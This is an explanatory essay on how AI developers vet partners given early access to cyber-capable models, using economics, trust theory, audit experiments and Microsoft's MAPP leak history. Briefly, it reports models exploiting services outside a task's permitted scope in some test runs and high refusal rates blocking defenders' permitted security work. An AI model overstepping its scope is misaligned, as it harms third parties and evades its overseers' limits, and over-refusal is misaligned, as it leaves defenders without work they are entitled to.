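# Can AI developers verify that partners given early access to cyber-capable models share their safety norms?

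## Early access to cyber-capable models and what "sharing safety norms" means

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws at or near the level of a human expert. Since early 2026, the companies that build the strongest such models have released them first, or only, to selected outside organisations: security firms, software makers, operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, AI model evaluators, and governments. This is called a limited-access release, and the organisations that receive the model are called partners. OpenAI runs its releases through its Daybreak programme and Google through its Fairwind Program. Anthropic uses Project Glasswing for its Mythos-class models, which are those at least as capable as its Claude Mythos Preview.

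Developers give partners early access to cyber-capable models on the understanding that the partners will follow certain safety norms. A partner should attack only systems whose owners have agreed to it. When it finds a flaw in someone else's software, it should tell the maker privately and allow time for a fix before publishing, a practice called responsible disclosure. It should protect the model from theft and from people using someone else's login, and it should report any misuse by its own staff. A developer can write these norms into a contract, but it is much harder to find out whether a partner believes in them or will follow them when unobserved.

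### Why the same skill serves defence and attack

To fix a flaw that lets a malicious web page run its own code on a visitor's computer, an engineer has to find the faulty code, work out which inputs trigger the fault, and usually build a proof of concept, a small working attack that shows the flaw is real and later shows whether the patch has closed it. An intruder goes through the same steps, but then uses the attack on somebody's machine instead of writing a patch. Such skills and tools are dual-use, meaning they are useful for both defence and attack. The clearest example is penetration testing, an authorised attack on a system to find out how an intruder could get in. The tester may run exactly the same commands as an intruder, and they are lawful only because the owner has given permission.

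In November 2026, OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-6 Astra with extra training for security research. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). A flaw that has no fix because the software's maker does not yet know of it is called a zero-day vulnerability. The 81 flaws had remained after several generations of AI models had helped to harden Firefox.

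GPT-6 Cyber also reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. It produced working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of the kernel work at $1.2 million, which works out to about $1,270 per exploit. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a remote target, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and its predecessor 32.1%. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's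 scale for dangerous abilities.

OpenAI used these exploits defensively. It sent 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers with candidate patches, and Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of the Firefox flaws. But anyone who has a working exploit could still use it against machines that haven't received the fix.

Developers ordinarily rely on the model to refuse requests that look dangerous. This works well enough when a request reveals its purpose, but security requests often don't. In an example OpenAI published, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a proof of concept against a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. OpenAI describes the task as defensive, a check that a fix works. But the request contains little more than links to the flaw and an instruction to write the exploit, so it could have come from either a bank's security engineer or someone planning to rob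 the bank. The default model flags the chat as a possible risk and points the user to OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders.

Strict refusals therefore affect defenders too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models. On the benchmark RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra refused all of them even under Daybreak Blue, the more cautious of OpenAI's two tiers for defenders, according to ETV Bharat. If OpenAI loosened refusals for everybody, criminals would get the same capability. So developers restrict access by user. Approved users get reduced refusals, meaning the model declines fewer security requests, and everyone else gets the stricter setting. OpenAI still limits what approved GPT-6 Cyber customers can ask for where the result could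 severely harm critical infrastructure.

Developers still need to know who is using a model, even if the model is better behaved. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would exploit a service outside the permitted scope of a task. Without any added safety instructions, the model left the service alone in 99.93% of runs, up from 94.49% for its predecessor. This improvement helps prevent accidents, but the user sets the scope, and the model will tend to stay within it even if the user set it dishonestly.

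### The case for differential access

Sorting users in this way is called differential access, which means shaping who gets advanced cyber abilities so that defenders have the advantage. A 2025 framework for it begins by criticizing developers for looking at the harm an ability could do but seldom asking which defenders could use it safely. Withholding a model from everyone does not keep its abilities from attackers for long, because they can use open models slightly behind the best or steal a strong one, and a state's intelligence service can build its own. Defenders who have had no access are then badly prepared, which the framework calls "offensive overhang". OpenAI gives much the same reason for Daybreak in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, saying it wants trusted defenders everywhere to have frontier models before attackers use such AI at scale.

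The framework has three approaches, and the choice depends mostly on how capable the model is. "Promote access" suits lower-risk abilities. The developer makes the model widely available, perhaps publishing it outright, and may offer important defenders money or other incentives to adopt it. "Manage access" is for the middle range. The developer gives access to abilities in tiers, checks who its customers are and monitors them. "Deny by default" is for extreme cases, such as a model that would give a small criminal group the cyber capabilities of a state. Only a few rigorously vetted defenders get access, and they may have to work in an environment the developer controls. To judge how capable a model is, a developer can grade each of its skills on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), and go by the highest grade.

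Defenders also differ in maturity (how securely and competently they can use a model) and criticality (how much others would suffer if attackers got into their systems). Keystone defenders, such as operating system makers and large security vendors, rate high on both, and their fixes reach many downstream users. Low-maturity critical actors, such as a water utility with hardly any security staff, are just as critical but far less able to defend themselves. Lower-criticality force multipliers, such as some good independent researchers, are people and firms whose own systems are not vital but whose work protects others.

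In the framework's worked scheme for authorising security researchers, a developer would give a large number of white-hat hackers abilities that the public doesn't get, such as generating exploits, to make open-source software safer. Nobody can vet so many people closely, and they tend to have weaker security than a big company, so the developer would limit what they get and monitor how they use it. In the framework's sample tiers, a trusted researcher could have the model build a proof-of-concept exploit but not a detailed plan of attack on a named target, while a keystone defender would face almost no limits.

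Under a much stricter scheme, the model's operator, possibly a government, would keep the model almost entirely to itself and carry out high-end penetration tests for others as a service. This would remove most of the need to trust partners, but the operator could serve only as many organisations as it had time for.

Any version of this has drawbacks. Vetting slows honest defenders down, and tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor organisations. Partners also become targets, since thieves who can't breach the developer may be able to breach a partner. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who run open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the guardrails removed. This is a serious objection for any defender stuck in a middle tier. The whole strategy is also temporary, because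 the head start lasts only until open-weight models catch up.

Practice in late 2026 looks closer to "manage access" than to "deny by default", even for the strongest models. OpenAI says Daybreak includes thousands of security professionals. GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected customers of the upper tier, Daybreak Red, and OpenAI plans to extend it to all customers in that tier. These are large groups to trust with a model in OpenAI's top risk class. The framework grades defenders on maturity and criticality, which show how well a partner can use the model and how much its security matters to others. These grades don't help much in deciding whom to trust, because a partner could score high on both while intending to break every rule.

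Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon shows how short partners' head start can be. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced Fairwind on 2 September as a limited-access programme for governments and trusted partners. It had more than 650 partners, according to Business Today's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence*. On 30 September, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the new model, which went to Fairwind's defenders first. Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote, "Safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach" (quoted in BOL News, *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*). These defenders and Google's own teams would get a version without cyber guardrails, while Google kept adjusting the guardrails for everyone else using early testers' feedback, according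 to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). General release came on 13 October with a second post titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), which gave partners a lead of thirteen days. Their access to the version without guardrails is probably a more lasting advantage, and it makes the choice of partners matter even after a model is public.

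### Identity, custody, conduct and values

Asking whether a partner shares a developer's safety norms combines four questions that need different kinds of evidence: who the partner is, how well it can guard the model, what it does with the model, and what it values.

Identity is the easiest to check. Banks have long used know-your-customer and know-your-business (KYC and KYB) checks to establish that a person or company is who it claims to be, by comparing the applicant's claims with passports, company registers and similar records. But an applicant can pass these checks and still fail on custody, which means keeping its access secure. Suppose a regional hospital group passes and is given access, and its security team shares a single login. If one member has used the same password on another site, a ransomware gang could buy it from a leak and gain access to the model, even if everyone at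 the hospital group is honest.

A developer can ask for evidence of custody, the partner's ability to guard the model, or can enforce the safeguards itself: a separate account for each user, multi-factor login, and connections only from approved networks. A penetration-testing firm could have all of these in place, and keep every outsider away from the model, but still fail on conduct. For example, a tester who is behind on a job might let the model follow a connection out of the client's network and into that of a supplier that hasn't agreed to any testing.

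A partner's conduct includes which systems it attacks, what it does with the flaws it finds, and whether it admits to mishaps. Logs can show much of this if someone keeps and reads them. Some customers want zero data retention (ZDR), meaning the AI provider keeps no record of their prompts and outputs, which leaves the developer with little to review. Even complete logs can't show what a partner would do in other circumstances. A security company might spend a year under observation, attacking only permitted targets and reporting every flaw to the software's maker, while its owners see disclosure as a contract term and unreported flaws as something to sell. They will sell one when the monitoring lapses or a buyer offers enough money. Until then, the company's logs will look the same as those of a competitor that would refuse the buyer.

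Those two companies differ in their values, meaning what each would do if breaking the norms were profitable and nobody would find out. A year of good behaviour under monitoring is weak evidence of a partner's values, because both companies would behave well while monitored. If a partner reported misuse by its own employee that the developer had no other way of discovering, that would be stronger evidence.

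Google's published conditions for Fairwind cover part of this list. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page addresses custody by requiring user-level authentication and phishing-resistant login, restricting the cyber model to a partner's internal security teams, and forbidding partners to share or resell access. It addresses conduct by permitting dual-use work, such as malware analysis and authorised threat simulation, only for defence or academic research. It also obliges partners to track their employees' use, so the organisation under scrutiny holds much of the evidence. Google also runs background checks on applicants to verify their security history and "analyze their record of ethical operations". These checks come closer to assessing values than any other condition on the page, but they cover only conduct from before the applicant had a tool this strong.

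Nobody can inspect a partner's values directly, so developers have to infer shared safety norms from checks on identity, custody and conduct. If those checks indicate a partner's values fairly reliably, careful screening and monitoring may be enough. Otherwise, a developer has to expect that some partners will pass every check without sharing its norms, and has to limit in advance how much damage any one partner could do.

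## What screening can reveal about a firm's values

A developer can try to infer a firm's values from application forms, references, certificates and later perhaps logs. How much this evidence reveals depends on how often firms that share the developer's norms would produce it, compared with firms that don't.

Suppose 90% of applicants share the developer's norms, and a background check passes 95% of those firms and 60% of the others. About 93% of the firms that pass share the norms, so a pass raises the developer's confidence in a firm from 90% to 93%. If both groups passed at the same rate, that confidence would stay at 90%, however thorough the check looked.

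A bank can't observe whether a borrower will repay, but it can estimate the risk because it has seen thousands of loans succeed or fail and can adjust its rules. A developer screening partners gets much less feedback. A firm that secretly sells a flaw it found with the model looks the same afterwards as a firm that never found the flaw, so the developer may never learn which of its checks worked. Dishonest applicants also know roughly what the developer is looking for and can prepare.

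### Signals that cost the untrustworthy more

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied a similar problem in hiring. An employer can't see how productive applicants are before it hires them, but it can see their education. Spence calls education a signal because applicants can change it, at a cost, and age an index because they can't. A signal separates more productive applicants from less productive ones only if it costs the more productive ones less. Otherwise everyone who faces the same wage offer makes the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it.

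In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who reaches the threshold is left with 2 − *y\**, which is less than 1 if the threshold is above 1. A more productive worker is left with 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 if the threshold is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

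AI partners are harder to sort than Spence's two groups, which gain the same rise in pay from the signal. A dishonest security firm may gain more from access than an honest one, because it can do the honest work and also sell flaws. Suppose access is worth $1 million a year to the honest firm and $3 million to the dishonest one. A requirement separates them only if it costs the honest firm less than $1 million and the dishonest firm more than $3 million. A certification that costs each firm $200,000 keeps neither out. One that costs each $1.5 million would be worse than no certification, since only the dishonest firm would pay for it.

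Spence adds that a signal can be informative about one quality and not about another. A security certificate is probably easier for a well-run team to get than for a careless one, so it is decent evidence that the team can guard the model. But it isn't noticeably easier for an honest team to get than for a dishonest one, so it is little evidence of honesty.

A deposit might do better. Suppose each partner puts down $10 million and loses it if the developer proves misuse. An honest firm temporarily gives up the use of the money and runs a small risk of a false accusation. A firm that plans to sell flaws has to weigh the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 40%, it expects to lose $4 million, which is more than access is worth to it, so it doesn't apply. If the chance is 10%, it expects to lose $1 million, and it applies. So how well the deposit works as a signal depends on how well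 the developer can detect misuse. The dishonest firm might also take the access and sell nothing, which would give the developer a partner that behaves well without sharing its norms.

A firm's history may reveal more about its values. Some firms spent years reporting flaws to software makers for little or nothing when they could have sold them. Giving up that money is harder for a firm that cares about nothing else than for one that also cares about the people using the software. A patient dishonest firm could still give up the sales now, because a good record can win access to a valuable model. It had no such reason before limited-access programmes existed, so older conduct is better evidence, and the firm can't go back and change it. But the people who made those decisions may have left.

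### Trust that rests on interest

The political theorist Russell Hardin's account of trust requires less than good character. One party trusts another because it believes the other values their continuing relationship and so has its own reasons to take the first party's interests seriously. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes this definition from Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), where he writes that "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests".

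On this account, a developer should look at what a partner stands to lose. A large antivirus company that expects early access to every new model for the next ten years has a strong interest in keeping the developer happy, while a contractor that plans to close in six months has almost none. The developer can learn a fair amount about these interests from accounts, contracts and ownership records, and more than it can learn about the partner's character.

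The interest can also disappear. If the relationship is worth $2 million a year to a partner and a buyer offers $20 million for a single exploit, selling is in the partner's interest unless it expects the developer to find out and the consequences to be severe. Early access also loses value when the model goes on general release, which for Gemini 4 Argon took thirteen days. A partner that expects early access to the next model still has that access to protect.

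Some philosophers object that a person who keeps commitments only out of self-interest is reliable but not trustworthy, because trustworthiness takes goodwill or moral character. Hardin did not count every reliable arrangement as trust either. *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a book Hardin edited, cites his example of holding a gun to somebody's head, where the gunman can be nearly certain of obedience but the relationship isn't one of trust. A developer that can read a partner's logs and cut off its access at any moment has a milder form of the same power.

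### Whether reliable conduct is enough

Perhaps the developer doesn't need trust in either sense. Cook, Hardin and Levi, in *Cooperation Without Trust?*, argue that a society can function well without it, because people have other ways to secure cooperation, such as concern for their reputations. Similarly, a developer needn't care why a partner reports flaws and guards its logins, so long as it does. A contract can set penalties. An established security vendor also depends on its customers' confidence, and could lose far more from a public scandal than from losing access to the model. Spence also allows for the effect of reputation. Signalling costs matter in Spence's model because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, whereas prominent firms that return often can build one.

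This reply seems right for most of what partners do. If misuse would probably be discovered and the firm has a lot to lose, its private attitude to disclosure makes little practical difference. Incentives are much weaker where misuse is hard to detect, where one sale could bring in more than the firm could ever lose, or where the firm is about to go bankrupt and has no future with the developer to protect. In those cases, the developer has to rely on the partner's values.

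Someone also has to set up the incentives after the partner joins. In *The waitlist is not the control*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, Kale (2026) separates a vendor's decision to admit a customer from that customer's readiness to use cyber AI. And a penalty on the company may not deter an employee who is selling software flaws on the side.

### Whether a company has values apart from its staff

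The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can hold values, though this isn't obvious. They consider a company an agent in its own right if it forms beliefs and aims and acts on them with reasonable consistency, and they think its attitudes can differ from those of its members.

The argument starts from a problem with voting. The three directors of a hypothetical security firm agree that it should report a flaw to the software's maker if, and only if, the flaw is serious and no client contract forbids reporting it.

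| | Is the flaw serious? | Do contracts allow a report? | Should the firm report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for reporting the flaw and then votes against reporting it. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions like these if it must work for any consistent set of opinions, count every member equally, and settle each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. The firm therefore has to relax one of these conditions or risk inconsistency. It could vote only on the two reasons and let the conclusion follow, but then it would report the flaw even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

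A developer that interviewed these directors one at a time would conclude that the firm opposes disclosure in this case. It would do better to ask who decides about disclosure, by what procedure, and what happened the last few times. Conversely, conscientious engineers can work at a firm whose sales procedure allows it to sell flaws to anyone who pays. A new owner can also quickly replace a good procedure while keeping the same staff and company name.

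Whether or not "the company's values" is just shorthand for its people, rules and incentives, a developer vetting the firm has to examine its people and procedures. Good procedures don't guarantee protection against a criminal insider, who can use the firm's login while ignoring its values.

### A few misusers among many users

Because individual users matter, so does the size of a programme. Suppose a programme has 200 organisations with 50 users each, or 10,000 users in all. If each user independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to misuse the model, there will be ten such users on average. Suppose also that the developer's screen rejects 80% of them and 5% of honest users.

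The screen rejects about 500 honest users and eight misusers, so more than 98% of the people it rejects are honest. On average, two misusers get in. Each user has a 0.0002 chance of being a misuser who passes (1 in 1,000, times 20%), so the chance that at least one misuser gets in is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)^10,000, or about 86%.

A screen that caught 99% of misusers would let in 0.1 misusers on average, and the chance of letting in at least one would fall to about 10%. That accuracy would be remarkable, since people can hide their intentions, and even then the chance would rise as the programme grew. With 650 partners, roughly the size of Google's Fairwind in September 2026, and the same 50 users each, it would be about 28%.

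These numbers are made up, and the true share of willing misusers could be far from 1 in 1,000. If it were 1 in 20,000, the 80% screen would do as well as the 99% screen does above. The result also depends on the assumption that users are independent. Suppose instead that 1 firm in 1,000 consists entirely of willing misusers and the rest have none. Applying the 80% screen to firms then leaves only about a 4% chance that such a firm gets in. But that firm would bring fifty misusers, so the average number admitted is still two. A developer worried about scattered individuals should probably focus on limits for each user, while one worried about whole firms has more reason to investigate owners and past dealings.

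People also respond to being screened. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models people who pass themselves off as something they are not, and others who decide how hard to look for them. If detection is moderately accurate, the model predicts that very few may try, even where the stakes are as high as in genocide. How many try depends on how much the other side cares about catching them, not on how badly the mimics want to pass. An 80% screen could therefore work better than calculated, because some dishonest applicants would never apply. But the screen wouldn't deter an employee who was honest when the firm joined and ran into debt a year later.

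### When the people who check don't check

All of this assumes that someone runs the screen as written. The best evidence on whether people do comes from the trade in shell companies, which have no real business and are used by criminals to hide money. The Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, says authorities must be able to find out who really owns such a company. In practice, this depends on whether the agents who set up companies ask their customers for proof of identity.

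In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the agents ask. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which documents the agent required. They randomly chose which version of the email each agent received. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In another, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. In a third, he was a citizen of a country that people associate with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.

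Of the replies, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% didn't ask for any. Obvious warning signs of corruption made little difference. In the international sample, 8.7% of baseline emails led to an offer with no identity check, compared with 8.9% of emails that suggested corruption. Agents were more careful with the terrorism version, for which the figure fell to 5.4%.

Agents asked for certified documents in 15.2% of cases when the email suggested corruption, compared with 18.9% at baseline, which particularly worried Findley and colleagues. Most of this gap comes from agents who didn't answer. Among those who did, the shares were about 33% and 34%, so agents seem more likely to have ignored the risk than to have made things easier for corrupt customers. Silence usually wasn't a sign of caution, since 91% of the international agents who had never replied also ignored a harmless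 follow-up.

Telling agents about the international rule had almost no effect. In the United States, mentioning that the tax authority enforces disclosure cut the share of emails that got an offer without identification from 11.1% to 7.6%. Outside the United States, offering extra money for confidentiality lowered the rate at which agents asked for certified documents from 18.9% to 14.2%. The researchers conclude that a significant proportion of agents will take a bribe to break the rules. That seems too strong, because offers with no identity check at all didn't become more common.

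General reputation was a poor guide to whether agents would ask for identification. A customer would have had to approach about 25 agents in tax havens before finding one who asked for none, but only about 8 in rich countries. A developer that vetted partners by their country or general standing could misjudge them in the same way.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared these results with a second round from 2020–21. After a decade of stricter rules, offers without identification had risen from 8.7% of emails to 10%, and demands for certified documents had fallen from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of agents, so the comparison is tentative, but it gives no sign of improvement. In the first round, agents in countries with stricter laws complied somewhat more often, which suggests that rules had some effect. One of the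 decade's main reforms was the creation of public registers of company owners, many of which accepted declarations without proof. The British register, for example, had an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". The attestations that users sign in some AI programmes have the same weakness if nobody checks them.

The agents in this experiment correspond to an AI developer's vetting team, or to a reseller that signs up customers on the developer's behalf. Their failure rate probably doesn't carry over to a developer. An agent earns a fee from each customer and seldom suffers when a shell company launders money, whereas a developer could face a public disaster if the wrong customer got its model. The researchers also stopped once they received an offer, without buying anything, so some agents might have asked for documents later. And the experiment tested only whether agents checked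 customers' identities, which wouldn't tell them what the customers valued.

The method may be more useful to developers than the numbers. A developer could pay outsiders to apply under false identities, some with obvious warning signs, and count how many its own staff approve. It could also have someone offer to buy unreported flaws from a partner. This would come closer to testing values than any questionnaire, because the partner would think it could profit in secret. It would also mean deceiving honest firms. Once word got round, partners would suspect that any buyer might be a test. A refusal would then be weak evidence of a partner's values, although the developer would still want partners to refuse.

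### Who chooses and pays the inspector

A developer that can't judge a partner directly may rely on an outside auditor, and then it matters who the auditor works for. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid about $480 on average. That was well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples for an audit, which suggests that auditors often didn't take them all.

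*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state regulator on 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more.

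Audits under the old system were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Plants also reduced their pollution, with the dirtiest reducing it most, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn their true emissions.

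Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that these firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system. A firm's values were presumably the same at both sets of plants, so this supports the view that incentives can produce reliable conduct without shared values. It also means that a developer should be cautious about inferring a partner's values from its conduct, since an auditor seen only at plants under the new system would have looked much more honest than it was.

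The experiment can't show which change caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when pay became tied to accuracy, which suggests that money mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise the pay change separately. Some false reporting also continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

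AI developers could copy much of this. If a partner hires the assessor who certifies its security, the assessor has the same reason to please its client as Gujarat's auditors had. A developer could instead assign assessors at random, pay them from a common fund and have someone else repeat one inspection in five. This should work reasonably well for custody, since a second visitor can see whether staff share logins as easily as the first. It would work less well for misuse, because the colleges could re-measure a chimney that was still smoking, but a partner that sold a flaw once leaves nothing similar to measure again. The evidence would have to come from records, and under zero data retention the developer would have none of its own.

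The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from its partners and might prefer not to hear that a large customer is careless. It would be better for an outside body to appoint the assessors. Gujarat's regulator could also do serious damage to a plant that broke the rules. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants. A developer can withdraw access or sue, but withdrawing access does little to a partner that already has the exploits it wanted.

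## Microsoft's early-warning programme for security vendors

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given vetted security vendors details of flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before the company publishes the fixes. It is the longest record of a developer trusting security firms with early access to dangerous information, and it includes one confirmed breach of that trust and two suspected ones.

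Microsoft publishes most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of the month, known as Patch Tuesday. Attackers can take a fix apart to find the flaw it repairs. By 2008 the tools for doing this were so good that antivirus makers were racing attackers to understand each update, according to Van Horenbeeck (2012), whose team ran the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). The vendors needed the details to write signatures, the patterns their products use to recognise attacks. Some customers test an update for days before installing it, and a signature may be their main protection until then.

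In 2012, MAPP members typically received a technical write-up of each flaw, instructions for recognising the files or network messages that trigger it, and a list of the traces an attack leaves behind. They also got a proof-of-concept file that triggered the flaw without doing harm. Microsoft provided all this for free. It forbade members to release their protections before Microsoft's update, presumably because attackers could use a new detection signature to help find the flaw.

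### What Microsoft asked of members

Under an older version of the rules, Microsoft required a vendor to sign a non-disclosure agreement, practise some form of responsible disclosure and sell products that protect Microsoft's customers. The vendor couldn't make or sell attack tools, including penetration-testing software. AI developers would find this ban hard to copy, since penetration testers are among the people they want to help. New members got 24 hours' notice before Patch Tuesday. Members with a good record could qualify for five days' notice, and a small invited group that helped test the guidance sometimes got weeks. The rules contained nothing about the laws of a vendor's home country.

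Members now also have to report, 10 and 30 days after each Patch Tuesday, which flaws they covered and how their protections performed. The reports are decent evidence that a member did the defensive work, but hardly any evidence about leaks, since a firm can write an excellent signature and still pass the vulnerability details to somebody else.

### The 2012 leak

On 13 March 2012, Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Two days later, Microsoft learned of public code that could crash unpatched machines. Wee (2012) wrote in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that the code's details appeared to match what Microsoft had sent to members of MAPP, its early-warning programme.

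Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had found the flaw, recognised part of the code that had turned up on a Chinese site. It was a packet, a small unit of network data, that he had written himself. He had sent it to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to software makers, Infosecurity Magazine reported. That narrowed the search to those who had handled the packet, who included Auriemma, the Zero Day Initiative, Microsoft and the MAPP members. Some people suspected Auriemma and the Zero Day Initiative, but both denied being the source.

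On 3 May, seven weeks after the code appeared, Microsoft announced that a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had breached its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft had removed the firm and strengthened its controls, according to Wee's *MAPP Update*. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak* noted that Microsoft wouldn't say how it had identified DPTech or exactly what the firm had done. The claim of a breach therefore rests on Microsoft's own finding. The public can't tell whether DPTech's managers approved the leak or one careless engineer caused it, a distinction that would matter to a developer trying to learn about a partner's values.

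### The Exchange attacks of 2021

Around 18 February 2021, Microsoft told MAPP's top tier about a critical vulnerability in Exchange, its email server software. Over the last weekend of that month, hackers broke into Exchange servers on a huge scale. Microsoft released the fix on 2 March. The attacks compromised more than 60,000 systems, according to TechCentral. Microsoft blamed Hafnium, a group it described as sponsored by the Chinese state.

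Some members had received proof-of-concept code along with the warning. Microsoft said it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside the company, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Investigates Whether Leaked Proof of Concept*. People familiar with Microsoft's inquiry told Bloomberg, whose report TechCentral republished, that the inquiry focused on at least two Chinese firms among the programme's 81 members. Four members said they had given Microsoft detailed logs of their network activity, in some cases without being asked. A firm with something to hide would probably be less willing to share its logs, but a member that volunteers them can choose what to include, and a leaker would have had time to remove evidence.

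Microsoft had also sometimes put watermarks, or distinctive marks, in the code it shared that could help to trace a leaked copy, though it's unclear whether it did so in February 2021. A watermark can't help if the leaker doesn't pass on the code itself, but reads the write-up and explains the flaw over the phone.

The public case for a leak therefore rests mostly on timing, which is ambiguous because hackers who had found the flaw on their own could have attacked on the same weekend to use it before a fix arrived. Microsoft never publicly named a culprit. More than four years later, *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (The Wire China, 2025) still described the matter as a suspicion about two unnamed firms.

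### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

In May 2025, a Vietnamese researcher broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft notified MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). The first attacks came on 7 July, a day before the fix. The exploit also bypassed that fix, which attackers supposedly hadn't seen yet. Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers*, citing The Register, quotes Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative as saying, "A leak happened here somewhere." The campaign eventually breached more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft attributed it to hackers in China, including two state-sponsored groups.

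A leak would explain the attacks of 7 July fairly well, but much of what followed could have happened without one. *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (Claims Journal, 2025) reported that the July fix hadn't completely closed the flaw. A wave of attacks that hit around 100 organisations came later that month, when anyone could study the faulty fix. Even the first attackers might have found the flaw themselves or learned of it from somebody outside MAPP. Microsoft's spokesman, David Cuddy, said there were "multiple working theories on the cause" and didn't comment on what the investigation had found (Claims Journal, 2025). By late 2026, Microsoft hadn't publicly named a source.

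This time Microsoft did not name any particular member. In July 2025 it restricted all members in countries that require firms to report flaws to the government, including China. These members would no longer get proof-of-concept code. They would get only a general written description, which Cuddy said would be sent at the same time as the fix.

### Judging firms by their home country's law

Microsoft has since built this distinction into its tiers. In December 2025, all new members started at the lowest tier, with six hours' notice, and firms under a mandatory-disclosure law could never leave it. By April 2026, Microsoft described the lowest tier as the one for firms under such laws and let other new members start at 24 hours, although a summary table on the same page kept the old wording. A Chinese member with a clean fifteen-year record now gets less notice than a new member from elsewhere.

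| Tier in 2026 | Notice before Patch Tuesday | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours, no proof-of-concept code | Firms that must report flaws under their country's law |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | New members with no such duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced members that share threat data and have no such duty |
| Validate | Not published | Invited members that test Microsoft's guidance and have no such duty |

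Applicants must also tell Microsoft about any obligation to report flaws to third parties. But Microsoft didn't expel the Chinese firms. The Wire China counted 19 of them among roughly 100 members in 2025, and in November 2026 Microsoft still listed at least ten of the 19, including Alibaba and Baidu.

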